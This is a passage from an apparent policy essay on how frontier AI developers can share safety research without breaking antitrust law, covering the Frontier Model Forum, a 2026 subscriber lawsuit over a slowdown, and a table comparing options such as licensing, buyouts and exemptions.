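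*The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces these limits. The limits would be hard to enforce anyway, because if an engineer learned how a rival's model became good at hacking and used the lesson to improve coding in general, the finished weights probably wouldn't reveal it.

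The comment also suggests that company lawyers may approve sharing sensitive research with other developers when they wouldn't approve publishing it, which is an advantage over relying on published papers. But the Forum's three subjects don't clearly cover training methods, so a member can withhold its best safety technique without breaking the agreement. The agreement also leaves out some developers that most need help, such as xAI and DeepSeek, which received failing grades for safety this summer. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies.

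### When cooperation becomes collusion

Competitors that cooperate on safety may break antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Exchanging jailbreaks is unlikely to be a problem, because each company remains free to release whatever it likes. Agreeing to delay new models is much riskier, because it commits competitors to offering customers less.

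Arguing that a restriction on competition makes people safer may not be a defense under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding prevented low prices from leading to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, reasoning that Congress had chosen competition and that courts couldn't make exceptions whenever they thought it was dangerous.

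In his essay of 12 September 2026 calling for a slowdown, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

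The case may be weak. The plaintiffs rely largely on the executives' public statements, and supporting a slowdown isn't the same as agreeing to delay a model. But the case could still discourage companies from discussing safety, because antitrust plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, and even a successful defence is expensive.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an effort earlier in the year to put a narrow antitrust exemption for AI into the annual defence bill. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to protect legitimate work on security risks. A 2015 cybersecurity law set a precedent by protecting companies from antitrust claims when they exchanged information about threats.

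Opponents suspect the companies' motives. The Trump administration called their request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, meaning it would protect the companies from newcomers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to it.

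Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help. One pointed to industries that had used safety as an excuse for standards that suppressed competition. Another argued that agencies can change guidance more easily than Congress can change a law, which is a good reason to prefer guidance in a fast-moving field. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't say how many experts replied, so this is a small set of informed opinions rather than a survey of the profession.

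Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. They can also ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal antitrust agency, for an advisory opinion. The two agencies are updating their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

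Guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so the subscribers could have sued even if the Justice Department had approved the companies' discussions. An older law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, gives companies some protection from such suits. If they notify the government of a joint research project, they face actual rather than triple damages, and courts must judge the project under the rule of reason. The law could suit joint work on safeguards, but a plain agreement to slow down probably wouldn't qualify as research.

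### Comparing the options

The table compares the likely effects of each option. These are rough judgements, because the effects of compulsory licensing have been measured only in older industries and nobody has tried most of the other options on AI.

| Option | Safety sharing | Proliferation | Racing | Investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patent pool or pledge | Small gain, because most methods are secret | Little change | Little change | Little change |
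| Compulsory licence for patented safety methods | Small gain without know-how | Little change | Little change | Small loss if owners expect more licences |
| Compulsory licence for weights | Some gain for licensees | Large increase | Smaller prize but shorter leads | Probably a large loss |
| Buyout or prize | Potentially large gain | Little change if someone screens the methods | Little change | More safety research |
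| Conditional protection | Moderate gain if the remedies are valuable | Small decrease if it deters copying | Longer leads but higher stakes | Small gain |
| Frontier Model Forum | Moderate gain among members | Small risk of leaks | May build trust or reveal a close race | Little change |
| Antitrust guidance | Moderate gain | Little change | Small improvement if it helps rivals talk | Little change |
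| Exemption for a slowdown | Small gain | Delays new dangerous abilities | Large improvement if all major rivals comply | Probably a loss |

Some of these options would work better together. A government could buy a safety method and, instead of publishing it, distribute it through a body like the Forum with limits on its use. That would suit a filter that attackers could evade if they knew how it worked. The body would have to admit developers that aren't members now, including some that current members regard as copyists. The Justice Department could approve the arrangement in advance through a business review letter, and should find it fairly easy to accept because every company could still release its models whenever it chose.
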